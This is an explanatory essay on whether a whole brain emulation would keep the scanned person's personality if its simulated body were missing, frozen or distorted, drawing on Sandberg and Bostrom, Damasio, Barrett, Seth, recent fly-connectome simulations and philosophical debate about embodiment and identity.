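# How a Missing or Imperfect Body Could Change the Personality of an Emulated Mind

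## What an emulated mind would receive from a body

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a person's brain in software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model, which should behave in essentially the same way as the original. The best-known plan is Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

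Throughout a person's life, nerves carry signals to the brain about touch, balance, the stretch of a full stomach and the beat of the heart, and the blood brings it sugar, oxygen and hormones. A copy of that brain in a computer would receive only what programmers supplied, which might be a good imitation of these inputs, a crude one or nothing. It is an open question whether the copy would keep the temperament, attachments and convictions of the person who was scanned, even if the software ran.

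### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a system that mimics the outward results of another system, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal definition, a system S has a state x(t) that changes under inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system T, with its own rule F, simulates S if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and yields the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

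Brains are probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would diverge from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

An emulation could reproduce f perfectly and still become someone rather different if its inputs, I, changed, and the body accounts for a large part of I. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that a direct copy of a human brain could behave in unintended ways if it got physical details wrong or received different inputs. The paper compares this to identical twins, who share their genes but can lead very different lives.

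The distinction between simulation and emulation matters for personality. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory trace or report that it had none. Similarly, programmers could tune a simulation to keep sounding like its cheerful original whatever happened to its virtual stomach, whereas an emulation would respond to the stomach as that person's brain would.

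### Routes from the body to the brain

Signals from the body reach the brain by nerve and by blood. Sensory nerves from the skin, muscles and joints enter the spinal cord, which carries touch, limb position, temperature and pain up to the brain, along with some signals from the internal organs, such as the ache of a full bladder. Nerves in the head carry sight, hearing, smell, taste and balance. The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem through the neck to the heart, lungs, stomach and gut. Some of its fibres slow the heart, but most carry signals to the brain. These end in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells low in the brainstem. From there, signals travel to the hypothalamus, which governs hormones and appetite, to the amygdala, which is active in fear, and through the thalamus to the insula, a fold of cortex that tracks the state of the body.

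Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's inner state: heartbeat, breath, hunger, temperature. Much of it never reaches awareness.

The blood carries signals more slowly and more widely. Cortisol, thyroid hormone and the sex hormones pass into the brain and alter how neurons work, sometimes within minutes and sometimes over weeks. Fat tissue releases leptin and an empty stomach releases ghrelin, and both change appetite. Other molecules cannot easily cross the barrier between blood and brain, but a few small brain regions lack a tight barrier and are exposed to the blood directly. Sandberg and Bostrom list nutrients, hormones, salinity, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals as chemical influences. They point out that people notice most of these only when they produce something like hunger or thirst.

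The brain also acts on the signals it receives. A set point is the value of a bodily variable that the brain acts to maintain, such as a core temperature near 37 degrees. Allostasis is regulation by prediction, in which the brain prepares the body for a need before it arises. For example, a sprinter's heart speeds up on the starting blocks, before the muscles need extra blood. An emulated brain would keep its set points and predictions, since they are part of its wiring, and would keep sending commands to a body that might not respond.

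Some of the learning that supports standing and walking is stored in the spinal cord rather than the brain, so a copy of the brain alone would lose much of this control, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. A generic cord might adapt, but perhaps only after months of the emulation's own time, during which the virtual body would be more or less paralysed. They think scanning the original cord too would add almost no work, since it has about 13.5 million neurons and weighs 2.5 percent as much as the brain. They raise a similar concern about the retina and the clusters of nerve cells that help run the internal organs.

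### From a threat to a heartbeat and back

When a dog lunges at someone, signals from the eyes reach the amygdala, which activates the hypothalamus and brainstem. Within about a second, these reduce the vagus nerve's slowing effect on the heart and raise activity in the sympathetic nerves, which leave from the spinal cord. Some sympathetic fibres end on the heart and speed it up at once. Others end in the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline into the blood. Over the next several seconds, the adrenaline makes the heart beat harder and faster and prompts the liver to release sugar.

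The body then sends signals back to the brain. Pressure sensors in the walls of the great arteries fire with every beat, and the vagus and a neighbouring nerve carry their signals to the nucleus of the solitary tract. Hardly any of the adrenaline enters the brain, so the brain registers it mainly through its effects on the heart and other organs. The brain has to interpret the pounding along with everything else it knows, since a racing heart goes with fear at the gateway and with joy at a finishing line. If the dog still looks dangerous, the brain keeps sending the same commands to the body. If the dog turns out to be on a chain, the vagus slows the heart again, the body clears the adrenaline within minutes, and the sensors fire less.

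Brain emulation copies only the part of this loop that lies roughly above the neck. The copied brain would send out the commands, but programmers would have to simulate the glands, the heart, the arterial sensors and the delay between them. Psychologists disagree about how much of the fear depends on the signals the body sends back.

### The body as software

Sandberg and Bostrom divide an emulation system into three programs. The brain emulator runs the copied brain and the chemistry closely tied to it. The body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into muscle contractions and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulator supplies the floor, the air and other objects. A robot could take the place of the simulated body and environment, and the body simulator would then only translate between nerve signals and hardware. They hold that in the short term a brain needs a body and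 a world only to keep it functioning. Over longer periods, in their view, embodiment and communication become important. They cite 1960s research in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed mental deficits within days.

A simulated body can be adequate or convincing, in their terms. An adequate one produces enough information of the right kind for the emulation to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original body. They draw the same distinction for the environment, and suggest that a convincing environment might be necessary only if the long-term mental well-being of emulated people is at stake, since an adequate one would probably feel confining.

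They thought neither version would need much computation. They estimated that simulating all of the body's roughly 600 muscles would take about a hundred trillion operations per second, and that a convincing environment for every sense would take several hundred trillion, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would need. A simple model of blood oxygen, they thought, might be enough for breathing and exertion. Simple nutrient and hormone models could be added to the extent that anyone wanted a realistic response to hunger and eating, but pain from simulated inflammation might be unnecessary. They concluded that the body was not a major bottleneck, because early emulations need only an adequate one.

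They reasoned the same way about body chemistry. A simulation would have to cover the substances that cross from blood to brain. They estimated that the human metabolome, the full set of small molecules in the body's chemistry, contains 2,000 to 2,500 compounds. Most of these change over seconds or longer, whereas neurons work in milliseconds, so the chemistry would be "relatively simple" compared with the brain model. That count comes from sources from 2003 and 2007, and catalogues of human metabolites have since grown many times larger. They also acknowledged that if proteins and their interactions mattered too, the model would have to handle about 650,000 interactions.

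Even with a far larger count, simulating body chemistry would probably take little computing power. Knowing what to simulate is harder, because someone has to establish what each level of each hormone does to each type of neuron. The roadmap describes the closely related task for the brain's own signalling chemicals as a sizeable challenge.

The scheme has another gap, because a body simulation could meet both the adequate and the convincing standards and still change the person. Most of the personality changes discussed below are of this kind. The adequate standard covers only function, so an emulation that walks, talks and solves problems has an adequate body even if it has become bleak or reckless. The convincing standard covers how the body feels, but most chemical signals produce no sensation of their own. A person could find a virtual body perfect in every respect while its thyroid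 hormone ran at half the proper level.

### Missing, frozen and distorted signals

A body simulation can fail in three ways. One is to leave out a signal entirely. If the virtual body has no working stomach and no ghrelin, the emulation never feels hungry.

A frozen signal is present but stuck at one level. Cortisol, for example, normally peaks soon after waking and falls to its lowest around midnight. If programmers copied its level from a morning scan and never updated it, the emulation would have morning levels of cortisol at all hours. This mistake is easy to make because a constant is the simplest thing to write when nobody knows the right formula.

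A distorted signal varies as it should but has the wrong size or timing. If the heartbeat signal arrived ten seconds late, the emulation would feel its heart pound after it had seen that the dog was chained. If the brain ran too fast for the body model to keep up, all the body's signals would be distorted in this way.

A brain may or may not adjust more easily to having no signal than to having one that keeps contradicting what it sees, so it would be a mistake to rank these cases by how much of the signal is missing.

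### What might change in a person

"Personality" in everyday speech covers several things that a faulty body could affect separately. An emotion, such as fear of a dog, is a short, coordinated response to something that matters to the person. It combines a feeling, a bodily change and an urge to act. A mood is milder, lasts for hours or days and often has no particular object. Emotions, moods, hunger and fatigue are all states, or passing conditions.

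A trait is a lasting disposition to feel, think and act in certain ways, and a person's traits together make up their personality. An anxious person is not anxious all the time, only more often and more easily than most. Traits are hard to judge in an emulation because a lasting software fault can look like a change in personality. Someone whose virtual gut produced constant nausea would be irritable every day for years, and friends would reasonably say that their character had changed. Repairing the software would test this, because the irritability would fade within a week if it was only a long-lasting state but would remain if a trait had changed.

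A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting and would stand by on reflection. A person can keep a value despite often acting against it. For example, an exhausted father who shouts at his children may value patience as much as he ever did.

Finally, emotion regulation is the processes by which people change which emotions arise, how strong they are and how they show. The man at the gateway can take another street tomorrow, remind himself that the dog is chained, or breathe slowly until his heart slows. Slow breathing works through the body, so an emulation could use it only if someone had modelled the lungs, the heart and the nerves that link them to the brain.

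### The state of emulation in 2026

Work on human brains is still very far from any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some simulations have as many units as a human brain, but they use much simplified neurons and serve as tests of computing hardware.

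The signals most clearly connected to mood are among the least well modelled. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and noradrenaline, change how whole populations of neurons respond, whereas an ordinary transmitter passes a message from one cell to the next. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 neuromodulators and judged that modelling all their interactions was probably crucial because they affect mood, learning and perception. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that models still largely omitted neuromodulation, and that researchers had validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 modulators and related peptides. They list hormones among the signals an embodied emulation would have to encode, but leave open whether emulation must include the whole body or can isolate the brain. They also state that they do not address personality preservation.

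The nearest thing to an emulation with a body is a simulated fruit fly. Researchers have published connectomes, or complete wiring diagrams, of the fly's brain and of its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, and in 2026 several groups connected them to simulated bodies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the one that drew the most public attention. Its model of about 140,000 brain neurons exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. Taste and touch on the antennae affect what the fly does. Vision also enters the network, but the company calls it somewhat "decorative". The company lists internal state, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing, and notes that a living fly responds differently to the same stimulus depending on hunger, arousal and mating state.

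In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a network of 172,433 neurons without training it. Its only sensory inputs were smells and looming objects, and it had no neuromodulation. Their model fly reached about 30 of 32 odour sources, while a version with shuffled connections reached 6. A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the set-up and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule that used a single number from the network. With that number held fixed, a shuffled network navigated as well as the intact one. Minnick and colleagues had already stated that the rule, not the wiring, computes the turn.

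Muñoz Arias included many more bodily signals: joint angle, load on the legs, taste, smell, touch, vision and the balance organs used in flight. The wiring produced reflexes, but coordinated walking and stable flight needed engineered controllers. One experiment is close to a small-scale test of this report's question, because it kept the nervous system fixed and replaced the muscles with motors and artificial muscles. The reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of 40 such bodies. Under an engineered controller, walking speed varied between about 5 and 14 millimetres per second depending on the replacement. These results show which functions tolerate a strange body, but they cannot be extended to temperament. The model has no neuromodulation and its connections never change, so a bad body could not worsen the fly's mood or retrain it. None of these three flies has blood chemistry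 or a gut that can be empty.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of a worm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) says much the same of the viral videos of fly brains playing video games from September 2026, many of which relied on training around the connectome, and says that nobody has uploaded a fly. By the same reasoning, if an emulated person chatted in a familiar way, that would not show that their personality was intact.

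All evidence about human emulations is therefore indirect, coming from animal experiments and from people whose bodily signals have changed through injury, illness, hormone treatment, lost sleep or isolation. None of these cases matches an emulation exactly. A spinal injury removes signals but also brings grief, medication and dependence on others, while a hormone treatment changes one substance in a body that otherwise goes on working.

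## The view that the body is part of the person

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a brain scan, however detailed, would leave out part of the person. They make two claims that are easily confused. The causal claim is that the body keeps the brain alive and supplies its signals, so a change in the body can change the mind, but only by changing the brain. The constitutive claim is that the mind consists partly of bodily processes. A radio needs both a power station and a loudspeaker to play, but only the loudspeaker is part of the radio. The question is whether the heart, gut and glands are more like the power station or the loudspeaker.

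If the body only affects the person (the causal claim), a copied brain that received exactly the right signals would lose nothing, and engineers could treat the body as a source of data. If the body is also part of the person (the constitutive claim), the copy might receive all the right signals and still lack something, unless the software that produced them counted as a body.

The philosopher Ned Block used this distinction to criticize Alva Noë, who had argued that perceiving is a bodily skill and that a creature needs a body like ours to perceive as we do. Block replied that Noë had confused the causes of an experience with the experience itself. In Block's view, the right pattern of brain activity is enough for the experience to occur, even in a brain that has no body and was formed by chance movements of particles.

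### A vat that works would be a body

Thompson and Cosmelli, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, answer Block by way of engineering. Philosophers have long imagined a brain that lives in a tank and gets all its experiences from a computer. Following a suggestion of Daniel Dennett's, they ask what the tank would actually have to do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A living brain needs blood, or a fluid that does the same work. When one patch of the brain becomes more active, the vessels there bring it more oxygen and sugar. The vat therefore needs a pump, responsive vessels and some way to clean and replenish the fluid.
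2. How much each patch needs depends on the brain's own spontaneous activity, which no outside operator can dictate. The brain must therefore help to run the vat, just as the vat keeps the brain running.
3. For ordinary experience, the brain also needs signals that fit its own movements. If it turns the eyes left, the signals in the optic nerve must change to match, fibre by fibre. Nobody could store the right signals in advance, because the possible sequences of movement multiply too fast.
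4. Every signal also disturbs the brain's chemical balance, and the life support has to correct this at once. Stimulation and life support must therefore form one system, which the brain steers through sense organs and movable parts of its own.
5. A system that maintains itself and controls its own dealings with the world is a body, whatever its material.
6. So any vat that works is a substitute body, and the brain inside it is not disembodied after all.

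This is a good argument against taking the thought experiment lightly, but it supports the constitutive claim less than it seems to. Thompson and Cosmelli concede that the state of the brain might still determine the character of the experience, which is most of what Block asserted. Their conclusion is about explanation. They hold that nobody can explain consciousness by studying the brain apart from the body, because disconnecting the brain from the body changes the brain.

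They also answer two arguments that experience arises in the brain alone. Jesse Prinz observed that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks experience, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. They reply that such studies start with someone who is already awake, and that the harder problem is why the person is conscious at all. To explain that, they point to the brainstem and other deep structures that regulate the body. But those structures are inside the skull, so a whole brain emulation would include them. Andy Clark suggested that experience may depend on millisecond timing that only the brain can achieve, with the slower body only supplying input. They reply that light passes through the moving eye faster than the brain builds up a response to it, and that fast processes could be necessary for experience without being sufficient.

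The argument changes when the brain is software. An emulated neuron does not starve, so programmers could hold its oxygen level steady and leave out most of the body's life-support machinery. The premise about movement still applies. An emulation would need signals that depend on what it had just done, so even an accurate recording of a heartbeat would not be enough.

Thompson and Cosmelli say that the sense organs and limbs can be synthetic but must be real, not virtual, mainly because they think computing or storing the input would be an impossible burden. But a simulator only has to compute the next moment's input, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to take little computing power.

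A larger gap is that this argument concerns consciousness rather than personality. A substitute body could give a brain what it needs to be conscious while being nothing like the person's original body.

### Damasio's markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed his ideas about the body's role in decisions by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their intelligence, memory and language were normal, but they chose bad business partners, could not plan a working day, and lost money and friends. They also showed little emotion in situations where others would have felt a good deal. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio proposed that their poor decisions and lack of emotion had the same cause. In his view, people use bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, to narrow down their choices, and these patients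 could no longer produce them.

Suppose a woman's job with a charming but domineering man ended in humiliation. Her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of person and the bodily state she was in at the time. Years later, a similar man offers her a job. As she imagines accepting, the link activates the amygdala and brainstem, her stomach tightens, and signals from the stomach return to the insula and the neighbouring cortex that maps the body. The unpleasant state marks the imagined future as bad. She may notice it as a warning, or it may influence her decision without her knowledge. Either way, she has fewer options left to reason about. Damasio (1996) argues in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* that without such markers, the options become almost equal, and the person must work through them by logic alone or choose on impulse.

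Damasio called this route through the stomach the body loop. He also described an "as-if" loop, in which the prefrontal cortex and amygdala make the body-mapping cortex take on the pattern it would have had if the stomach had tightened, while the stomach itself does nothing. In *Feeling Our Emotions*, an interview in Scientific American, he gave the example of sympathy, where someone who pities a sick friend recreates some of the pain internally. People acquire these shortcuts as they grow up, but only after the body has gone through the reaction enough times for the brain to learn it.

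An emulated adult would therefore arrive with a large stock of shortcuts. It is unclear how well it could rely on them, partly because Damasio's emphasis changed over time. In *Descartes' Error* he doubted that as-if feelings are the same as real ones, and called them "rebroadcasts" as opposed to "live performances". He argued that the brain can send commands to the body but cannot predict how hormones and other chemicals will act in tissues whose condition changes from hour to hour, so it needs signals from the body to register the result. Two years later he wrote that the as-if loop had superseded the body loop and was possibly used more often. Both views can be true, in which case an emulation without a body might handle familiar decisions much as before, while its feelings became fainter and more uniform, and it would have no bodily reactions from which to learn new markers.

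Damasio's evidence that a mind needs current information about the body came largely from anosognosia, a condition in which people with paralysis do not recognise that they are ill. These patients remember their names, families and jobs. When told that an arm does not move, they may admit it but soon forget. Some joke about their condition and others are sullen. Damasio thought they had lost track of the body's present state and were relying on an old picture of it, which is a worrying precedent for a body simulation with frozen signals. But these patients have brain damage that has destroyed some of the machinery for receiving and using the body's signals, whereas an emulation would have that machinery but lack the signals.

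Damasio argued that a brain in a vat, sending no signals to a body and receiving none, would not have a normal mind. Realistic imitations of the body's signals at the cut ends of the nerves might give it "some mind", he thought, but the experimenter would then have built a substitute body and proved that the brain needs one. He also doubted that anyone could match the variety of real bodily states.

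The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found Damasio's argument confused. He argued that either the imitation is exact, in which case the mind should be normal, or it is not, in which case nobody has carried out the thought experiment. Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio on the grounds that most of the brain's input results from its own unpredictable activity, so an exact match is probably impossible in a noisy world. Shapiro's dilemma is logically sound, but any real emulation would fall between his two cases because its signals would be good though inexact.

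### Feeling as prediction

Damasio treats feeling as the brain's perception of a change in the body, whereas the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Anil Seth start from the brain's predictions. In Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which *Understanding Emotions* summarises, the brain uses past experience to predict what is about to happen and what to do about it, and it sorts the resulting sensations under concepts such as anger or fear. The theory holds that no emotion has its own brain region. Emotions are built from a general sense of how the body is doing, drawn from such things as heart rate and energy balance, which the person interprets according to the situation.

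Barrett places allostasis and interoception at the "anatomical and functional core" of the nervous system. On her account, the brain's main job is to run the body, and emotion is part of how it does so. Rolls (2025) quotes the passage on this core in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* to dispute it.

In Seth's more detailed version, the brain sends predictions about the body down to the reflexes, which then act to make the predictions come true (Seth and Friston, 2016, *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*). If the brain predicts a fast heartbeat, the reflexes speed up the heart. Signals then return from the body, and any mismatch with the prediction counts as an error. The brain can reduce the error by revising its estimate or by acting on the body until it matches the prediction. According to *Increasing Our Insular World View*,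 a review for psychotherapists, Seth and Hugo Critchley suggested that the front of the insula compares the signals with the predictions. On this account, a feeling is what the brain currently predicts about the body at many levels at once.

How much weight the brain gives to a signal depends on how reliable it takes the signal to be, a quantity that these theorists call precision. In the simplest mathematical case, the brain's estimate is a weighted average:

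estimate = (w₁ × prediction + w₂ × signal) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the precisions of the prediction and the signal. Suppose an emulation sees a lunging dog and predicts a heart rate of 110, but a faulty body simulation keeps signaling 70. If its brain weights the two equally, it will estimate 90 and feel oddly calm. If it gives the prediction three times as much weight, it will estimate 100 and hardly notice the fault. The same fault could therefore greatly reduce one person's fear while leaving another's almost intact.

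This is only a toy calculation, and nobody has a full version for a human. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation*, a paper favorable to the theory, cautions that the match between allostasis and this kind of inference is so far only structural. To show that they are the same computation, someone would have to specify the brain's model, its errors and its precisions. An engineer deciding which bodily signals an emulation could do without would need the same information.

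If the theory is right, losing the body could affect an emulation's values and sense of self as well as its feelings. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) describe hunger, cold and fatigue as conditions that the brain infers and then tries to correct, by anything from sweating to buying an umbrella. They argue that this system also supplies an animal's basic sense of good and bad, since the animal has to judge events by their effect on its own state. They suggest that a lasting sense of self may arise from it too. An emulation with no bodily needs would then have lost one of the standards by which it found anything worth doing. Pezzulo and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which features of living things are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution.

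Rolls thinks these views give interoception the wrong role in emotion. In his theory, an emotion is a state produced by a reward or punishment, and its function is to give the animal a goal. Regulating the body is a separate function, though rewards often help with it. An insult, for example, can make someone furious without threatening their temperature or blood sugar. If Rolls is right, an emulation that could find things rewarding and punishing would still have emotions, even if it felt little of its body.

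### From bodies to uploads

Few of these theorists had emulation in mind. Writers who have applied the idea to uploads make considerably stronger claims, usually with less evidence.

In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, the economist Eli Dourado replied to his former teacher Robin Hanson, who expects emulated workers to transform the economy. Dourado argued that human minds evolved for the life of hunter-gatherers and already cope poorly with desks, sugar and too little sunlight. He claimed that 15 percent of people in rich countries are severely depressed. He thought that going from a modern body to no body would be a far greater change, so emulations would "almost certainly go insane". He suggested that programmers could supply the signals that come from exercise, sunlight and a good diet, but for every factor they remembered, there might be thousands they had never considered.

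The point about unknown factors is serious, since nobody has a list of everything the body does for the mind. The rest of his argument is weak. His depression figure is close to the share of people who have a major depression at some point in their lives, which is very different from the share who are severely depressed now. He also counts the differences between two ways of life without estimating their effects. Most of the thousands of differences might be harmless, and a prediction of near-certain madness requires at least a few to be disastrous and hard to find.

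In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess argues that an upload might well be conscious but would "in no way be recognizably human" unless its new body reproduced most of the powers and limits of the old one. These include hormones, pain, hunger, disease, inattention and lapses of memory. The upload would also need a human social life, with friends, enemies, jealousy and work. Bess sees a dilemma for anyone who hopes to gain by uploading. If the machine reproduces all these features of human life, the result is one more ordinary human being, but if it leaves out the limits to make room for new abilities, the person loses their humanity and no longer exists to enjoy those abilities.

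Bess groups together things that would have very different sources in an emulation. Inattention and forgetting depend heavily on how the brain works, so a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce them without a simulated body. Hunger and most hormones would have to come from the body simulation. Friends and work need other people. His standard is also only that the emulation be recognisably human, and someone could meet it while having become a different person.

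Zanichelli and colleagues set out a more exact case for rebuilding the scanned person's own body, along with the case against, and do not choose between them. The case for it is partly about skill. A person's movements fit their limb length, weight distribution and muscle strength, so a violinist might lose the ability to play in a standard body. The case is also about temperament, because capturing someone's usual mood and drives might require their own body chemistry rather than an average one.

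The argument from skill looks like the weaker of the two. Zanichelli and colleagues support it with 1994 experiments by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi, in which people reached for targets while a robot arm pushed their hands off course. Their movements went badly astray at first but became smooth again with practice. This shows that the brain fits its commands closely to a particular body but can also adjust them. No comparable evidence shows that a brain would correct for somebody else's hormones. The available tools are also better suited to simulating movement, which is the easier problem. Zanichelli and colleagues are encouraged by progress in body-simulation software, but the programs they name model muscles, joints and contact with objects and do not model blood.

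### A good enough body

Functionalists hold that a mental state is a pain or a belief because of its causes and effects, not what it is made of. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, traces the idea of emulation back to Hilary Putnam, who argued that two systems share a mind if their states correspond one to one and stand in the same functional relations, even if one system is electronic and the other consists of clerks with pencils and paper. Functionalists therefore answer that if bodily processes belong to this pattern of relations, engineers should copy them too. Hans Moravec, one of the earliest advocates of uploading, identified a person with the process "going on in my head and body".

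Much of the opposition has conceded that a body can be artificial. Thompson and Cosmelli say that a substitute body must share our body's functional organisation but need not be made of the same material, and Damasio allowed that realistic signals would amount to a substitute body. If so, a good enough simulation of a body meets the objection.

Improving the simulation would not settle one remaining disagreement. Thompson and Cosmelli compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which might make all its usual movements but digest nothing. Someone could say the same of an emulation with a virtual body, since its heart would not keep anything alive and the computer would keep running if that heart stopped. On the strictest reading of their view, a mind is part of how a living thing sustains itself, so the emulation might have no mind. A functionalist would answer that the virtual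 heart matters to the virtual brain in every way that a real heart matters to a real brain. The emulation would behave the same whichever view is right, with the same temper, loyalties and jokes, so the two sides could agree on what its personality is and still disagree about whether anyone has it.

For personality, the dispute is about how accurate the simulated body must be, and in which signals. Sandberg and Bostrom offered a test in a footnote, which Mineault and colleagues restate. Given the state of brain and body at a starting time, x(T₀), an effective simulation predicts their state x(t) at every later time to within some error ε. This standard is too strict for a person, because even an excellent copy of a chaotic brain will drift outside any small ε. It is also too vague, because it doesn't specify what x includes. If x covers only the firing of neurons over ten minutes, a simulation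 could pass with its hormone levels frozen, since many effects of hormones take days or weeks to appear.

The defenders of the body would set different requirements for the test. Thompson and Cosmelli's argument requires signals that respond to what the brain does, but they say little about whose body the signals should resemble. Damasio's requires detailed chemistry, because the brain cannot work that out for itself. Bess would include pain and disease, although Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation could probably do without the pain of inflammation. A man with chronic arthritis would surely ask the programmers to leave it out. By Bess's standard, that would make him slightly less human. Yet if a doctor cured him, his family would still consider him the same person, though they might find him more cheerful and less patient with other people's complaints.

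## The view that the brain alone carries the person

The arthritic man's family would probably say that his brain holds whatever makes him who he is, and that his joints only affected how he felt. People who hope to preserve or emulate human brains generally agree. They accept that a brain needs a body, but they think that any suitable body will do, just as someone who loses a leg can walk on an artificial one. Their argument has three premises:

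1. The structure of the brain, chiefly the pattern and strength of its connections, stores a person's memories and traits.
2. Signals from the rest of the body change only the person's states.
3. Changing or losing a state neither ends a person nor puts someone else in their place.

If all three are true, an emulation could keep the original personality in a generic body, one built to a standard design instead of copied from the scanned person.

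Sandberg and Bostrom assume a version of this view in their roadmap and call it brain-centredness. Under this assumption, engineers need to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body to produce accurate behaviour. The assumption is weaker than the argument above, because the necessary parts could include every gland. They also expect that building emulations would test many of the roadmap's assumptions.

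### Memory and temperament

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) imagines a man with a swollen brain artery that is about to burst. Surgeons could repair it if they cooled him to 10 degrees and stopped his heart for an hour, but at that temperature his neurons would stop signalling to one another. He decides that his self could not survive the pause, refuses the operation and dies a week later. Surgeons have used this operation since the late 1950s, and Hayworth points to hundreds of reports of patients who went on to live well.

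Hayworth infers that whatever makes someone a particular person must lie in the brain's lasting structure, because the person comes back after brain activity stops. Sandberg and Bostrom draw a similar conclusion from people who wake from comas or recover after nearly drowning in icy water, though they expect an emulation to lack memories of the time just before the scan. These cases are good evidence that a person can survive a complete stop in brain activity, but they provide no evidence about the effects of a generic body, because every patient woke up with the same heart, glands and gut as before.

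The evidence about structure is strongest for memory. Aurelia Song, whose company Nectome works on preserving people at the end of life, cites experiments in which researchers marked the synapses (junctions between neurons) that changed while an animal learned something. When they reset only those synapses, the animal lost that memory but kept others from shortly before and after. The pattern lasts even as the material is replaced. The receptor proteins that help set a synapse's strength have a half-life of about 30 hours, while the synapse can last for years.

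Neuroscientists mostly accept this picture, but they are much less sure that a map of the brain's structure would be enough to recover memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 percent agreed that connections and their strengths are the main basis of long-term memory. Only 45.6 percent agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, even one detailed down to its molecules. Respondents gave a median probability of 40 percent that a map of a preserved brain, together with recordings from other brains, could yield an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers could also record from that brain while its owner was alive. Only about 8 percent of the people the researchers reached replied, so the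 exact figures deserve some caution.

All these questions were about memory, and a brain might store a shy disposition quite differently from a password. Hayworth addresses this difference by treating temperament as a kind of memory. For example, he may get furious when another driver cuts in front of him, while his friend John shrugs it off. Hayworth thinks both men have neurons that produce anger, and that the anger feels much the same to each, but that they differ in the learned connections between the sight of a swerving car and those neurons.

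Learned connections explain well why one person gets angry about traffic and another about politics, but not why the same driver forgives a rude manoeuvre in the morning and swears at one in the evening, after a bad night and no lunch. His connections have hardly changed in that time. Temperament seems to depend on both these connections and the chemistry they work in. Defenders of the view reply that hunger and tiredness produce only temporary states, so their view depends heavily on the premise that the body can do no more than that.

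### Replacing the body one part at a time

Many medical cases seem to show that the body influences a person's temporary states rather than their lasting traits. Patients keep their memories and characters after surgeons replace their hearts, lungs, livers or kidneys, and so do people who lose limbs or hear through cochlear implants. Transferring gut microbes from one person to another may affect the recipient's mood, but nobody thinks that this kills one person and creates another. People whose thyroid gland fails may become depressed and forgetful. A daily pill usually helps, and patients who take it want to feel like themselves again.

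Unlike damage to the rest of the body, a serious brain injury often leaves relatives wondering whether they are living with the same person. Yet surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and one team was awed to find that the children kept their memories, personalities and sense of humour. If a personality can survive the loss of half a brain, it seems reasonable to think it could survive a new stomach.

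Some transplant patients are said to have acquired their donor's tastes or memories, but these stories are weak evidence, and even a genuine case would presumably involve a change in the recipient's brain. A better objection is that most transplant patients have one organ replaced at a time, usually with another living human organ, and keep the rest of their body. An emulation would replace the whole body with software at once. Transplants show that a person can do without their original heart, but not how closely a substitute has to imitate it.

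Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to the spinal cord. They think a generic cord might cause months of paralysis, but that this would not be a major problem for personal identity, because people with spinal injuries keep their identity. Whether those people's emotions stay as strong is a separate question.

Defenders of this view also point out that someone who has been quadriplegic all her life can love other people. If engineers replaced her brain with a perfect emulation and gave it similar inputs and outputs, they argue, it would be strange for her to stop loving them. Critics answer that she needs comfort and could easily die, so love helps her to secure care. A digital person, they say, would need less care and might be more interested in getting a better body. They add that the same brain on a steady drip of cocaine would soon have different values. Defenders reply that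 cocaine changes people by acting on the brain, so the example supports their side. They compare the brain to an engine, which would produce less torque if thrown into the sea but would still be the source of that torque.

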